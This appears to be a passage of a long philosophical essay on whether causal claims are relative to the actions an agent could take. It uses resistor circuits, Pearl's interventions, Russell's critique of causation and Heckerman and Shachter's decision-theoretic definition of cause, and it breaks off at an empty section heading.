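# Whether causes are relative to the policies an agent could adopt

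## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Causation is the relation between a cause and its effect, such as friction in the earth's crust and an earthquake. Many accounts of causation leave agents out. On these accounts, the friction caused the earthquake whether or not anyone could have done something about it. Some philosophers, decision theorists and computer scientists hold instead that "C causes E" has a definite meaning only relative to a set of things an agent could have done, where an agent is anything that chooses among options. This view has several versions, some stronger than others, and some are much easier to believe. A very simple electrical circuit can show most of the differences between them.

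### One resistor, two circuits

By Ohm's law, the voltage across a resistor equals the current through it times its resistance. A resistor of 1 kilohm (kΩ) that carries 1 milliamp (mA) therefore has 1 volt (V) across it. A voltage supply can produce this state by holding the voltage at 1 V and delivering whatever current results. A current supply can produce it by holding the current at 1 mA, at whatever voltage that takes. Engineers say that the voltage causes the current in the first circuit and that the current causes the voltage in the second, even though meters on the two circuits show the same readings. A forum user called steve2152 asked how this can be so when the resistor is the same, and the online essay *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* took up the question.

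The engineers' usage is quite systematic. In notes for a course at Lehigh University, Schuster (2005) taught that a flow source, such as a current supply, causes the flow, while the reaction of the attached system causes the "effort", the general term that covers voltage. The simulation package 20-sim uses the same idea. Its resistor equation can be written as u = iR or i = u/R, where u is voltage, and according to *causality*, a page of the 20-sim manual, the choice depends on the other components. But 20-sim's *Sources* lists the causality of supplies as fixed.

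The circuits behave differently only when someone interferes with them. Each supply has a knob, which sets the voltage on the voltage supply and the current on the current supply, and the other quantity follows. Someone could also replace the resistor with a 2 kΩ one. Ohm's law gives the readings after each change.

| | Voltage supply | Current supply |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 V, 1 mA | 1 V, 1 mA |
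| After doubling the knob setting | 2 V, 2 mA | 2 V, 2 mA |
| After swapping in a 2 kΩ resistor | 1 V, 0.5 mA | 2 V, 1 mA |

Doubling the knob setting produces the same readings in both circuits, so those readings can't show which quantity is the cause. The swap can, because it changes only the current in one circuit and only the voltage in the other. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) makes the general point that acting on a cause changes both cause and effect, and that the asymmetry appears only when someone acts on the effect alone. A person who could turn the knob but never open the circuit could assume either causal direction without making a mistake.

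The ideal gas law is a similar case to the resistor. It relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas without identifying any of them as the cause. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) treats the direction of causation as depending on the intervention. If we compress the gas at a fixed temperature, for example, the new volume determines the pressure.

### Actions, policies and states of the world

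An *action* is something an agent can do at a given moment, such as turning the knob to 2 V. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. For example, "If the ammeter reads above 1 mA, turn the knob down; otherwise leave it" is a policy. With two possible readings and two possible actions, there are four policies, two of which assign the same action to both readings. The *available set* is the set of actions or policies we take the agent to be choosing from.

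*Decision variables*, such as the knob position, stand for the agent's options. Any other variable in the model is a *chance variable*, even if nothing random happens to it. For a technician who has no spare parts, the resistance is a chance variable, but it becomes a decision variable if she is given a box of resistors. The *state of the world* is everything that the choice does not affect and that, together with the choice, determines the outcome. For the technician without spares, it includes the type of supply, the wiring and the resistor in the circuit.

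Policies can change which causal arrow fits. Suppose the technician has a voltage supply and adopts the rule of adjusting the knob until the ammeter reads 1 mA. If a colleague swaps in the 2 kΩ resistor, the technician turns the knob up, and the circuit settles at 2 V and 1 mA, exactly as it would with a current supply. Real current supplies often work this way, with a feedback controller in place of the technician. Commenters on *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* therefore objected that the example is unfair, since voltage still drives current inside the supply. Others answered that a voltage supply is an idealisation too, and that hydraulics has a version with no feedback, because some pumps deliver a constant flow and others a roughly constant pressure just by how they work. I still think the objection has some force, because the technician's case shows that the arrow between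 two meters can depend on a rule that someone is following out of sight.

### Observing a value and setting it

A *causal model* is a set of variables with equations or arrows that give each variable's response to changes in the others. The standard mathematical form comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, a structural causal model has background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and a probability distribution over them. It also has a list of inner variables, with one function for each that computes its value from the others and the background. Their first example is a game in which someone rolls two dice, U₁ and U₂, and players learn only the sum X and the difference Y:

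X ← U₁ + U₂
Y ← U₁ − U₂

The arrow means "gets its value from", so unlike with an equals sign, the two sides cannot be swapped. Of the 36 equally likely rolls, six are doubles, so the difference is zero with probability 1/6. A player who learns that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show 1, so for her the probability of a zero difference is 1.

Now suppose the announcer ignores the dice and reports a sum of 2. This is an *intervention*, a change that sets one variable from outside the model and leaves the other equations as they were. The first line becomes X ← 2 and the second does not change. A false report does not affect the dice, so the probability of a zero difference is still 1/6. In Pearl's notation, P(Y=0 | X=2) = 1 while P(Y=0 | do(X=2)) = 1/6, and X has no causal effect on Y.

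The gap matters more in the chapter's medical example. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps them and harms everyone else. Nearly all the resistant patients have hypertension, no other patients do, and physicians mostly base their prescriptions on that symptom. About 74 per cent of those who take the drug survive, against 32 per cent of those who do not, which makes the drug look excellent. But if an official forced everyone to take it, 25 per cent would survive, and if she withheld it from everyone, 40 per cent would. Under the physicians' own policy, which responds to the symptom, about 44 per cent survive, more than under either of the official's policies.

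In the circuit with the voltage supply, the knob sets the voltage, and the voltage and resistance determine the current. In the circuit with the current supply, the knob sets the current, and the current and resistance determine the voltage. Both models fit the initial readings, but they give different results when someone sets the resistance to 2 kΩ and changes nothing else.

That last condition raises a difficulty. An intervention is an operation on a model, but swapping a resistor is a physical action, so someone has to say which actions correspond to which interventions. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate this with an invented dialogue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar brings B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have also intervened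 on A. She accepts his experiment only when A stays unchanged, so her prediction cannot fail.

The same move can protect a wrong claim about causal direction in the circuit. Someone who insists that current causes voltage, even with a voltage supply, should expect 2 V after the swap, but the meter still shows 1 V. He can reply that the swap intervened on two things, doubling the resistance and halving the current, and that his equation then gives 1 V. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if anyone may match actions to interventions in this way, every causal model that fits the undisturbed data passes every test. They then examine five ways of fixing the match in advance so that a model can fail. Their result does not settle whether causes are relative to agents, but it shows that an experiment counts against a causal model only if we have already decided which interventions the experimenter's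 actions correspond to.

### Three claims to keep apart

The *definitional claim* is that causal statements have no definite truth value until someone specifies an available set. Heckerman and Shachter's definition of cause relative to a set of decisions is one version of it, and a remark of Pearl's about modelling the whole universe is another. Janzing and Garrido Mejia come close to the claim when they write that "it is the set of available actions that defines causality". They propose listing the elementary actions first. X then causes Y if every listed action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or preserves X and changes the relation. If the knob and the swap are on the list, this definition gives the engineers' verdict on both circuits.

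Their own example, an urn of red and blue balls, supports the definitional claim better than the resistor does. A player can exchange a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and can add or remove a red ball. Exchanges change both counts but keep their total constant, so a fixed rule still links them, while adding or removing a red ball leaves the blue count unchanged. By the definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If the player can add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the direction reverses by symmetry, although the urn and its contents are the same. The two circuits, by contrast, contain physically different supplies. Janzing and Garrido Mejia aim their proposal at abstract domains such as economics, and allow that in many technical devices inspecting the wiring can show what an action intervenes on.

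The *explanatory claim* is that a causal explanation informs an agent only if the agent could have acted otherwise. For example, if a technician can only read the meters on a sealed circuit, the claim implies that she learns nothing from being told that the voltage causes the current, even if the statement is true.

The *modelling claim* is that the right causal model of an environment depends on the available set. Either arrow is adequate for the technician with only a knob, but her colleague with the spare resistors needs the correct one. An argument for one of these three claims may not support the other two, so each needs to be assessed separately.

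*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* shows how someone can accept the modelling claim and reject the definitional one. The essay treats the choice of which "what if" questions a model should answer as mainly the modeller's, but the circuit determines the answers, provided that "the circuit" includes the supply as well as the resistor. With a voltage supply, a 2 kΩ resistor would reduce the current to 0.5 mA, even if a technician has no spare resistor. A comment below the essay describes a case without an agent, in which the circuit is left in the woods and an animal may knock the knob or a change in temperature may alter the resistance. This fits the usual notion of an intervention, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, has "no essential connection with human action".

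Another worry is that the direction of causation shouldn't depend on which variables an agent happens to be able to influence. Stern and Eva (2025), in *Causal Direction in Causal Bayes Nets*, imagine a bomber whose right hand a dog may bite. The bite affects which hand she uses to press the button, but not whether she presses it. Varying the dog's behaviour makes no difference to the chance of an explosion, even though pressing the button causes one. The same probabilities also fit a story in which the third variable, instead of the explosion, is whether she received orders to press. There the arrow runs the other way, from the orders to the pressing. Someone who could influence only the dog could not tell the two structures apart, yet Stern and Eva treat them as different. A defender of the definitional claim can answer that we recognise the difference only because we have other actions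 in mind, such as disconnecting the button.

Another commenter on the resistor essay objected to the word "can", arguing that saying we can swap the resistor, when nobody does, is already a claim about what would happen, so it can't be the physical basis for such claims. A reply in the same thread conceded the point and placed counterfactuals in the map after all, but insisted that the map still has to match the territory, which leaves far less room for choice than one might fear. Anyone who rejects the definitional claim because of the resistor example therefore has to explain what makes it true, in a circuit nobody ever touches, that swapping the resistor would have reduced the current to 0.5 mA.

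## The argument that a complete physical description contains no causes

Bertrand Russell and Judea Pearl each argued that a complete physical description contains no causes. A *complete description* is a full account of every physical fact at all times, together with the laws. Russell started from the form of the equations, and Pearl from the idea of an intervention. Both arguments challenge the obvious answer that physics makes the causal claim about the untouched circuit true. Ohm's law holds whether or not anyone opens the circuit, and together with the wiring and the supply it implies a current of 0.5 mA for a 2 kΩ resistor. If the circuit isn't enough, we can add the room, the planet and eventually everything else, until the description omits nothing physical that could make a causal claim true.

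### Equations between whole states

Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, attacked the maxim that the same cause always has the same effect. Putting a penny in a ticket machine does not guarantee a ticket, because an earthquake may upset the machine before the ticket comes out. We can add to the cause the absence of earthquakes and of everything else that might interfere. But a cause that guarantees the effect must then include the whole surroundings, which will almost certainly never recur, so a law about what always follows them would have at most one instance.

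Astronomers do not look for laws of that kind. Given the positions and velocities of some gravitating bodies at one instant, or their positions at two instants, they can calculate the positions at any other instant. Russell held that nothing in this calculation could be called a cause or an effect and that "there is merely a formula". *Causality in Physics* (2026) restates his view as the claim that physical laws are differential equations relating whole states of the world at different times.

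Russell was thinking of Newtonian gravitation, in which every body attracts every other one instantly, so calculating what happens at one place requires the whole of an earlier state of the world. In relativistic physics nothing travels faster than light, so the calculation requires only the part of the earlier state from which light could have arrived. That reduces how much of the world we have to include, but it doesn't supply a direction from cause to effect, because the corresponding part of a later state would work just as well.

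Russell argued separately that determination has no direction. The future determines the past in exactly the sense in which the past determines the future, he wrote, where "determines" means only that we can calculate one from the other. *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal* (2022) calls this the Directionality Argument. Cause and effect are not interchangeable, but if the laws are symmetric in time and A leads to B in one direction, then B leads to A in the other. Time symmetry requires more than being able to calculate backwards. In a counter that runs 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, every state has a definite predecessor, but a film of it played backwards would show it counting down, which breaks its rule. If a law is time-symmetric, the reversed film obeys it too. According to *Causality in Physics*, Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and the basic equations of quantum mechanics have this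 symmetry to a very good approximation.

Chance does not obviously restore the direction. *On Causality and Predictivity* (2026), which urges physicists to eliminate causality from the foundations of physics, argues that a quantum measurement involves as much uncertainty about the past as about the future. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, had made the similar point that if a measurement can take a system from one quantum state to any of many outcomes, then a given outcome could equally have come from any of many earlier states.

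Russell allowed that we may call one event the cause of another, as when a stone breaks a window, if the second has followed the first often enough for us to expect it again. But he thought that such sequences hold only where a system happens to be nearly isolated, and that they would fail if the rest of the universe were different, even under the same laws. Physicists never stopped using the word "cause". In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, a lecture printed at the end of his book *Causality*, Pearl (2009) quotes the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who noticed that nearly every issue of *Physical Review* has an article with "cause" or "causality" in its title.

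### Nothing outside the universe

Pearl took Russell's puzzle seriously because Newton's law f = ma, like Ohm's law, relates quantities but contains nothing that marks one of them as the cause. We say force causes acceleration, but nobody says the ratio of force to acceleration causes the mass.

His solution is to read causal claims as claims about interventions. Suppose a multiplier doubles X to give Y, and an adder then adds 1 to Y to give Z. If someone sets Y to 0, we delete the multiplier's equation, Y = 2X, and the adder's equation, Z = Y + 1, gives Z = 1. The two equations can also be written as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1. These have the same solutions, but as a list of components they describe a different device, in which setting Y to 0 makes X equal 0 and leaves Z free. A person who has the equations but no diagram of the components can't tell which equation to delete.

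Pearl then imagines Russell objecting that all the equations of physics together form the only model of the world, so there are no two models to compare. Pearl concedes this. If we include the entire universe, he says, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing remains outside to intervene. Scientists avoid the problem by studying a piece of the universe and treating the rest as background. He illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a hand and an eye. If we study the object in the drawing, the hand's motion causes a light ray to change its angle, but if we study the brain, the light ray causes the hand to move.

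Together, these points make the following argument:

1. The laws relate whole states of the world to whole states.
2. They allow us to calculate earlier states from later ones as well as later ones from earlier ones.
3. C causes E only if E would have been different had something from outside changed C and left the other workings as they were.
4. Nothing is outside the universe.

Therefore a complete description of the universe contains no causes.

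The weakest part of the argument is the requirement that the change come from outside. Someone who has another way to say what would have happened if C had been different doesn't need that requirement. A universe small enough to write out in full shows how much they would have to add to the physical description.

### A universe of two bits

This universe consists of two bits, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1. Time passes in steps, and the law is:

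a′ = a
b′ = a XOR b

The primes mark the values one step later. XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. So a never changes, while b flips at every step if a is 1 and stays constant if a is 0. Suppose the universe lasts for three moments and starts at (1,1), where the first number is a. It goes to (1,0) and then back to (1,1).

That is everything that ever happens. Would the last b have been different if the middle b had been 1 instead of 0? The law permits four histories, one for each starting state.

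| First state | Middle state | Last state | |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | actual history |
| (1,0) | (1,1) | (1,0) | middle b is 1, last b is 0 |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,1) | middle b is 1, last b is 1 |
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | middle b is 0 |

Two of the histories that didn't happen have a middle b of 1, and each differs from the actual history in one initial bit. If the first b had been 0, the middle state would have been (1,1) and the last b would have been 0. If the first a had been 0, the middle state would have been (0,1) and the last b would still have been 1. The law and the whole actual history don't determine which of these to use when asking what would have happened if the middle b had been 1.

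One natural reply is that the question was about b, so we should leave a at 1, which gives a last b of 0. This convention is sensible, but it adds something to the complete description, and it still doesn't provide a direction. With a at 1, a middle b of 1 requires both the first b and the last b to be 0. Applying the law twice restores the original state, so the same law also works backwards, and the actual history is the same in both directions. We therefore have as much reason to call the middle b a cause of the first b as to call it a cause of the last.

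### Breaking a law

Lewis calls laws deterministic if any two possible worlds that obey them perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. Under such laws, the present could have been different only if a law had been broken or the past had differed all the way back, and Lewis chose the first option.

Lewis's reasons come from how people ordinarily talk about what might have been. In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. We would normally say that if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so we can also argue that if he asked, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls this *backtracking* and thinks that it rarely lasts beyond the conversation that prompted it. Ordinarily, we keep the actual past until shortly before the supposed event, bring the event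 about with as little disturbance as possible, and work out what would follow according to the laws.

In the two-bit universe, this recipe gives b a final value of 0. The law fails once, when b stays at 1 instead of flipping after the first moment, and everything afterwards follows the law. But the recipe assumes the direction of time instead of deriving it. Lewis also complained that it left no room for exceptions, such as time travel, which he thought nobody should declare impossible in advance.

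Lewis wanted the asymmetry to follow from facts about our world. In his full theory, we compare possible worlds by their overall similarity to ours, and a small, local violation of law, which he called a miracle, reduces that similarity less than a large one. Suppose that President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button. A tiny miracle in his brain would have been enough to make history depart from its actual course. Returning history to exactly that course would have taken a larger miracle, one that removed his fingerprints, the click on the tape and the light already on its way into space. A world with our past and a different future is therefore more similar to ours than one with our future and a different past.

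Events in this two-bit system leave no traces such as fingerprints. Suppose the middle state is again (1,1), but the last state is the actual one and the first state can differ. The first state is then (1,0), and the law holds for one step but fails at the next, when b stays at 1. Like the previous alternative, this one contains one violation and matches the actual history exactly at one moment, so the two are tied. In this one, however, the last b is still 1. Lewis could accept that tie, since he expected that the asymmetry might break down in a world of one solitary atom.

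It would be more damaging if the asymmetry failed in ordinary cases, and Elga's *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* contends that it often does, in irreversible processes such as melting. Suppose an ice cube has melted in a glass of water. If we calculate backwards from the exact positions and velocities of the molecules, the ice cube re-forms. If we first disturb a few molecules very slightly, the same calculation almost certainly produces no ice cube. So there is a possible history in which the glass never held any ice and which needs only a tiny miracle to match ours from now on. Lewis's comparison was supposed to show that such a history would need a large miracle.

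### Changing the past

The alternative is to keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. Dorr's *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016) argues that, under determinism, if something had happened that did not, history would have been different all the way back, though typically only very slightly until shortly before the event. Russell had made a similar point about our present wishes. They depend on the past, so if they had been different, the past would have been different too.

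In the two-bit universe, "very slightly" does not distinguish between the two lawful alternatives, because each changes one bit of the first state. A larger universe would have more alternatives, but we would still need a standard for comparing them.

Both options also cause problems for theories of choice. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (2023), Gallow asks what would have been the case if you had chosen differently in a deterministic world. It sounds right that no miracle would have occurred, that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same, and that something would have been different. But under deterministic laws, the same initial conditions and no miracle give exactly the same history. If we also assume that whatever follows from two things that would have been true would also have been true, the three claims cannot all be true.

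Gallow uses a pair of bets to show a problem with supposing that choosing differently would have involved a miracle or a different past. You are certain that miracles never happen. A safe bet pays $10 if you are right and nothing if you are wrong, while a long shot pays $1 if you are right and $11 if you are wrong. You should clearly take the safe bet. Causal decision theory recommends the option that would bring about the best expected outcome. Suppose, as Lewis does, that choosing differently would have involved a miracle. If you take the safe bet, you get $10, but the long shot would have paid $11. If you take the long shot, you get $1, but the safe bet would have paid nothing. Either way the theory favours the long shot by a dollar, although you are certain that it pays only $1. The same problem arises with bets on the initial conditions if choosing differently would instead have involved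 a different past.

He avoids the problem by denying that we may combine the two claims about the laws and the past. He evaluates each with a causal model in which a choice alters only what lies downstream of it. One model contains your choice and the initial conditions, with no arrow between them, so the initial conditions would have been the same if you had chosen differently. Another contains your choice and whether a miracle occurs, and in it there would still have been no miracle. But he requires that every combination of values of a model's variables be possible. Your choosing differently, the actual initial conditions and unbroken laws are not possible together, so no single model can contain all three variables. Similarly, in the two-bit universe, a first state of (1,1), an unbroken law and a middle b of 1 are possible in pairs, but not all at once.

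The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz listed eleven objections in a blog post, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, and Gallow answered them below it in January 2023. One objection is that, on Gallow's account, you should accept a bet that there is no miracle and another that the initial conditions are the actual ones, but the account doesn't settle whether you should accept a single bet that pays the sum of the two. Gallow replied that separate bets don't always combine. For example, it can be rational to bet that a coin won't land heads, and to bet that it won't land tails, but not to bet that it will land neither way.

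Schwarz also expected that two correct partial models of the world would fit into a larger correct one. Gallow thought that this would require a new kind of model, and that developing one was worthwhile. Schwarz answered that Gallow should hope the project fails, because changing your choice in a model with all the variables would change the past, break a law or produce an impossibility, and Gallow's proposal was meant to avoid all of these.

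The objection closest to the problem of causes is about the direction of causation. Suppose a dam bursts and sweeps away the cars on a valley road. To imagine the road empty at that moment without having cars vanish, we imagine that none had driven onto it. But then whether cars were on the road when the dam burst passes Gallow's test for being a cause of whether they had driven onto it earlier. Gallow replied that variables have presuppositions that restrict the situations in which they have a value. Schwarz did not see how this would help. Unless someone can make that reply work, Gallow's models need something else to determine the direction of their arrows.

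### Seeing only part of the state

Christian List's work on free will suggests how there could be alternatives without a broken law or a past that looks different. To an observer of the two-bit universe who sees only b, (0,0) and (1,0) are the same state, 0. This makes b a *coarse variable*, one that gives several detailed physical states the same value. After a 0, she may see another 0, if a is 0, or a 1, if a is 1. Both continuations are possible at her level, although the law allows only one from each full state.

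Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, explains how List applies the idea to people. Many physical states of a brain and its surroundings give rise to the same psychological state. If physics is deterministic, each of these physical states has only one continuation, but the continuations can differ, so several actions may still be open to the agent. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List argues that these alternatives are real, not just a convenient fiction. Social scientists explain behaviour by treating people as choosing among options, and economists' decision trees have more than one branch. The absence of such alternatives from physics doesn't show that they are unreal, just as the absence of unemployment from quantum mechanics doesn't show that nobody is unemployed.

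Wright accepts the model's logic but thinks it misses the traditional problem of free will. Decision theorists try to explain people's choices, not to justify blame, so the alternatives in their theories may not be the sort that moral responsibility requires. This objection has little to do with causation, but his other one does. He argues that microphysical facts about agents' bodies can limit what the agents are able to do. If so, the alternatives at the level of agents are not as independent of physics as List needs. The two-bit observer would stop saying that a 0 can lead to either value if someone told her that a is 1. She could also infer this if she saw b go from 1 to 0, since a must then be 1 and the next b must be 1 too. In a universe with billions of particles, such details would be harder to infer.

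But openness at the coarse level doesn't settle the question about the last b. For someone who sees only the present value of b, a middle b of 1 can lead to a 0 or a 1, and it can also have come from either. The possibilities branch towards the past as much as towards the future, so we still have to decide which of them to compare.

### What people need causes for

Nancy Cartwright argued in 1979 that we need causation to determine which strategies are effective. *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere* (2025) calls her argument convincing, in a discussion of philosophers who follow Russell in finding no causes in fundamental physics.

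Pearl illustrates the point with a rooster whose crow regularly comes before sunrise. If the crow caused the sunrise, we could shorten the night by waking the rooster early. The looser notion of cause that Russell kept can't rule out this plan. He accepted that night causes day in his sense because day regularly follows night, and by the same test the crow causes the sunrise. Smoking is a harder case. Defenders of the tobacco industry suggested that an unknown gene might cause both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine. Cancer rates among smokers and non-smokers fit that explanation as well as they fit the explanation that smoking causes cancer. But a ban on smoking would reduce cancer only if the second explanation is true.

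These cases show that correlations are not enough for deciding what to do, but a complete description might still be enough, because it contains far more than correlations. It would include the tar in a smoker's lungs and everything the tar did there, but no rule for imagining that he had never smoked. We could suppose that a miracle stopped him, or that his past was different, in which case we would have to say which part of it. If we imagine him with different genes, his cancer might disappear for a reason that has nothing to do with cigarettes. This is the same choice as the one between the first a and the first b.

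A follower of Russell can accept what Cartwright says about strategies and still hold that physics contains no causes. *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere* reports that such philosophers usually retain causation in sciences other than fundamental physics. Some could regard it as perspectival, a real pattern that stands out to agents within the physical world. *Notions of cause*, a review of Russell's essay, also defends a conclusion close to his and explains why scientists still appeal to causes.

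### A direction from thermodynamics

Even if the laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, the history of our universe does not look the same in both. Ice melts in warm water, and nobody sees the cube re-form. Entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many detailed arrangements of particles would look the same on a large scale, was very low in the distant past and has been rising since. A complete physical description includes that history as well as the laws, so someone who thinks physics contains a causal direction can look for it in the history.

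One way to use the history is to keep the large-scale past as it was and vary only the microscopic details. A small change in Nixon's brain could then lead to a nuclear war, while the earlier fingerprints and tape recordings stayed the same. The rule also excludes a past without the melted ice cube, because that would be a large-scale difference. Elga connects entropy in this way with the fact that events leave many separate traces but have few separate signs in advance.

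The two-bit universe has no such history, since its states do not become more disordered. A defender of the thermodynamic reply can therefore accept that the two-bit universe has no causal direction and still hold that ours has one. I think this is a good answer to Russell's point about direction, at least for the part of the universe we live in. It is less successful as an account of causes, because entropy also increases between a barometer's fall and the rain that follows, yet the barometer doesn't cause the rain.

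The reply also makes causal direction depend on how the universe happened to begin. Price returned to these issues in *Where would we be without counterfactuals?*, a lecture for the centenary of Russell's address of 4 November 1912. In earlier work he held that causes and effects would swap roles in a world that ran in reverse. He thought that this, together with the symmetry of the laws, came close to settling the case for perspectivalism, the view that causal direction reflects the standpoint of agents. *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal* objects that we have no good reason to trust our concept of causation in such worlds. This objection weakens Price's argument, but it is not evidence that causes and effects would keep their roles.

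### From dynamics to agents

The two-bit universe supports only the conclusion that dynamics alone do not fix causes. To conclude that causes depend on agents, we would also need to know that only an agent's options could supply what the dynamics leave out. Pearl's remark about the universe doesn't show this, because it requires only a boundary between the system and its surroundings, and what crosses that boundary need not be a choice. Suppose that a third bit, c, can flip b once, just after the first moment. If c had been 1 instead of 0, the middle state would have been (1,1) and the last b would have been 0. The bit c could stand for a person's finger or a cosmic ray. Pearl points out that the theory of gravitation would let us predict how a meteor striking the moon would affect the tides, although we have no practical way of controlling the heavens.

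Putting an agent into the universe doesn't remove the difficulty either. Once the complete description includes c, three single changes at the start give a middle b of 1, where before there were two. The same difficulty arises for a person who flips b with her finger, since her brain and her past are also part of the description. If we say she could have flipped b, we still have to say what else would have been different.

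An available set helps because it specifies which alternatives to compare, which the complete description does not. Agency theorists think this list must come from what agents can do, while others, such as James Woodward and David Papineau, try to explain causation without appealing to agents. The definitional claim therefore needs a further argument that only an agent's options can provide the list.

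## Defining a cause relative to a set of decisions

In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), the computer scientist David Heckerman and the decision analyst Ross Shachter include the list of alternatives in the definition of a cause. In their theory, "C causes E" is incomplete without "with respect to decisions D". They accept that this departs from the traditional view of causation, but argue that it makes causal claims clearer. They also wanted to define causation without presupposing it, so they built the definition from concepts that decision theorists already used for other purposes.

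### Actions, states and consequences

These concepts come from the statistician Leonard Savage. In one of his examples, a bowl holds five good eggs, and a sixth egg may be bad. You can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. These options are your actions (Savage calls them acts), the condition of the egg is the state of the world, and what happens to you as a result is a consequence. If the egg is good, breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette and throwing it away gives a five-egg one. If it is bad, breaking it into the bowl leaves no omelette. If you don't know which consequence an action will have, that is only because you don't know the state.

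Heckerman and Shachter write X[S,D] for the value that a variable X takes in state S under action D. If o is the number of eggs in the omelette, then o[good, bowl] = 6 and o[good, throw away] = 5. D could also be a policy, since the notation requires only that D and S together determine the outcome.

Anyone can check an egg. In most problems, though, nobody can observe the state, because it includes what would happen under actions that the person does not take. For a smoker who is deciding whether to quit, there are four possible states:

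| State | If she continues | If she quits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | falls ill | stays healthy |
| 2 | stays healthy | stays healthy |
| 3 | falls ill | falls ill |
| 4 | stays healthy | falls ill |

If she quits and stays healthy, she was in state 1 or state 2 and will never know which. In general, with a actions and c consequences, there are up to cᵃ possible states.

A variable is *unresponsive* to the set of decisions D if, in each state the decision maker considers possible, it takes the same value under every action. It is *responsive* if two actions give it different values in at least one of those states. Cancer is responsive to the smoker's decision if she thinks she may be in state 1 or state 4.

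### Causes as what has to change

Responsiveness is enough to say that a decision causes something. To say that one chance variable causes another, Heckerman and Shachter needed a way of holding a variable fixed. They call X unresponsive to D *in states limited by Y* if, for every possible state S and every two actions D₁ and D₂,

Y[S,D₁] = Y[S,D₂] implies X[S,D₁] = X[S,D₂].

X is unresponsive to a set of decisions D in states limited by Y if no change of action alters X without also altering Y. A set of variables C is a set of *causes* of X with respect to D if X is unresponsive to D in states limited by C, and this is not true of any smaller part of C. C can contain both decision variables and chance variables. Only chance variables have causes, because the decision maker controls the decision variables.

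Their main example is a physician who either recommends a treatment or advises against it. The patient may or may not take the treatment, and may or may not recover. A state specifies both things for each recommendation, which gives 16 combinations. Here are six of them:

| Patient | If the physician recommends it | If she advises against it |
|---|---|---|
| Complier, helped | takes it, cured | doesn't take it, not cured |
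| Complier, always cured | takes it, cured | doesn't take it, cured |
| Defier, helped | doesn't take it, not cured | takes it, cured |
| Always taker, cured | takes it, cured | takes it, cured |
| Never taker, not cured | doesn't take it, not cured | doesn't take it, not cured |
| Ruled out | takes it, cured | takes it, not cured |

Heckerman and Shachter assume that four of the 16 states are impossible. In these states, the patient makes the same choice about treatment whatever the physician recommends, but recovers after only one of the recommendations.

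Taking the treatment is a cause of the cure with respect to the recommendation. The cure is responsive to the recommendation, since a complier whom the treatment helps recovers only if the physician recommends it, so the empty set is not a set of causes. Both recommendations lead to the same behaviour only for always takers and never takers, and each of these patients has the same outcome either way. The physician therefore cannot change whether a patient recovers without changing whether he takes the treatment. The recommendation itself is also a cause, because two actions that agree on the only decision are the same action. A later chapter, Shachter and Heckerman's *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, gives both as causes in a very similar case.

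Whether taking the drug counts as a cause depends heavily on the four states being impossible. Suppose some patients would take the drug in any case but recover only if their physician encouraged them. The bottom row of the table is then possible, and taking the drug is no longer a cause of the cure with respect to the recommendation, no matter how well it works for everyone else. The recommendation is the only cause. If the physician could also directly control whether the patient took the drug, taking it would again be a cause, jointly with the recommendation. Shachter and Heckerman describe a software upgrade with the same structure. The upgrade fixes old bugs but may introduce new ones, so the number of bugs fixed is not by itself a cause of the system's quality with respect to the upgrade.

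Statistics alone would not give these answers. Among patients who took the treatment, those whose physician had advised against it include defiers but no compliers. Their recovery rate may therefore differ from that of the other patients who took it, even if the recommendation has no direct effect on recovery.

The definition is also about what might differ, so it does not tell us whether the treatment cured a particular patient. The table can help answer that. Suppose the physician recommends the treatment, and the patient takes it and recovers. The table shows that he must be a complier whom the treatment helped, a complier who would have recovered anyway, or an always taker who recovers. Only the first would have stayed ill after the opposite advice. If the three states were equally likely beforehand, the probability that he would have recovered after the opposite advice is 2/3.

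### Gender and breast cancer

People often say that gender is a cause of breast cancer, although nobody chooses their gender at birth. Heckerman and Shachter imagine two decisions that could change it, a sex-change operation at birth and microsurgery on the chromosomes at conception. Someone might believe that the operation wouldn't affect whether the person later gets breast cancer, and that the microsurgery could, but only by changing the person's gender. For someone with these beliefs, gender causes breast cancer with respect to the microsurgery but not the operation. They say that in this case the unqualified statement that gender is a cause of breast cancer doesn't make sense.

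If both decisions are available and each reverses the person's recorded gender, the operation alone and the microsurgery alone produce the same gender but possibly different outcomes for cancer. Under their definition, gender by itself is therefore not a cause of breast cancer with respect to the two decisions together, although it was one with respect to the microsurgery. Adding an option can thus remove a cause as well as create one.

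### When only one action is available

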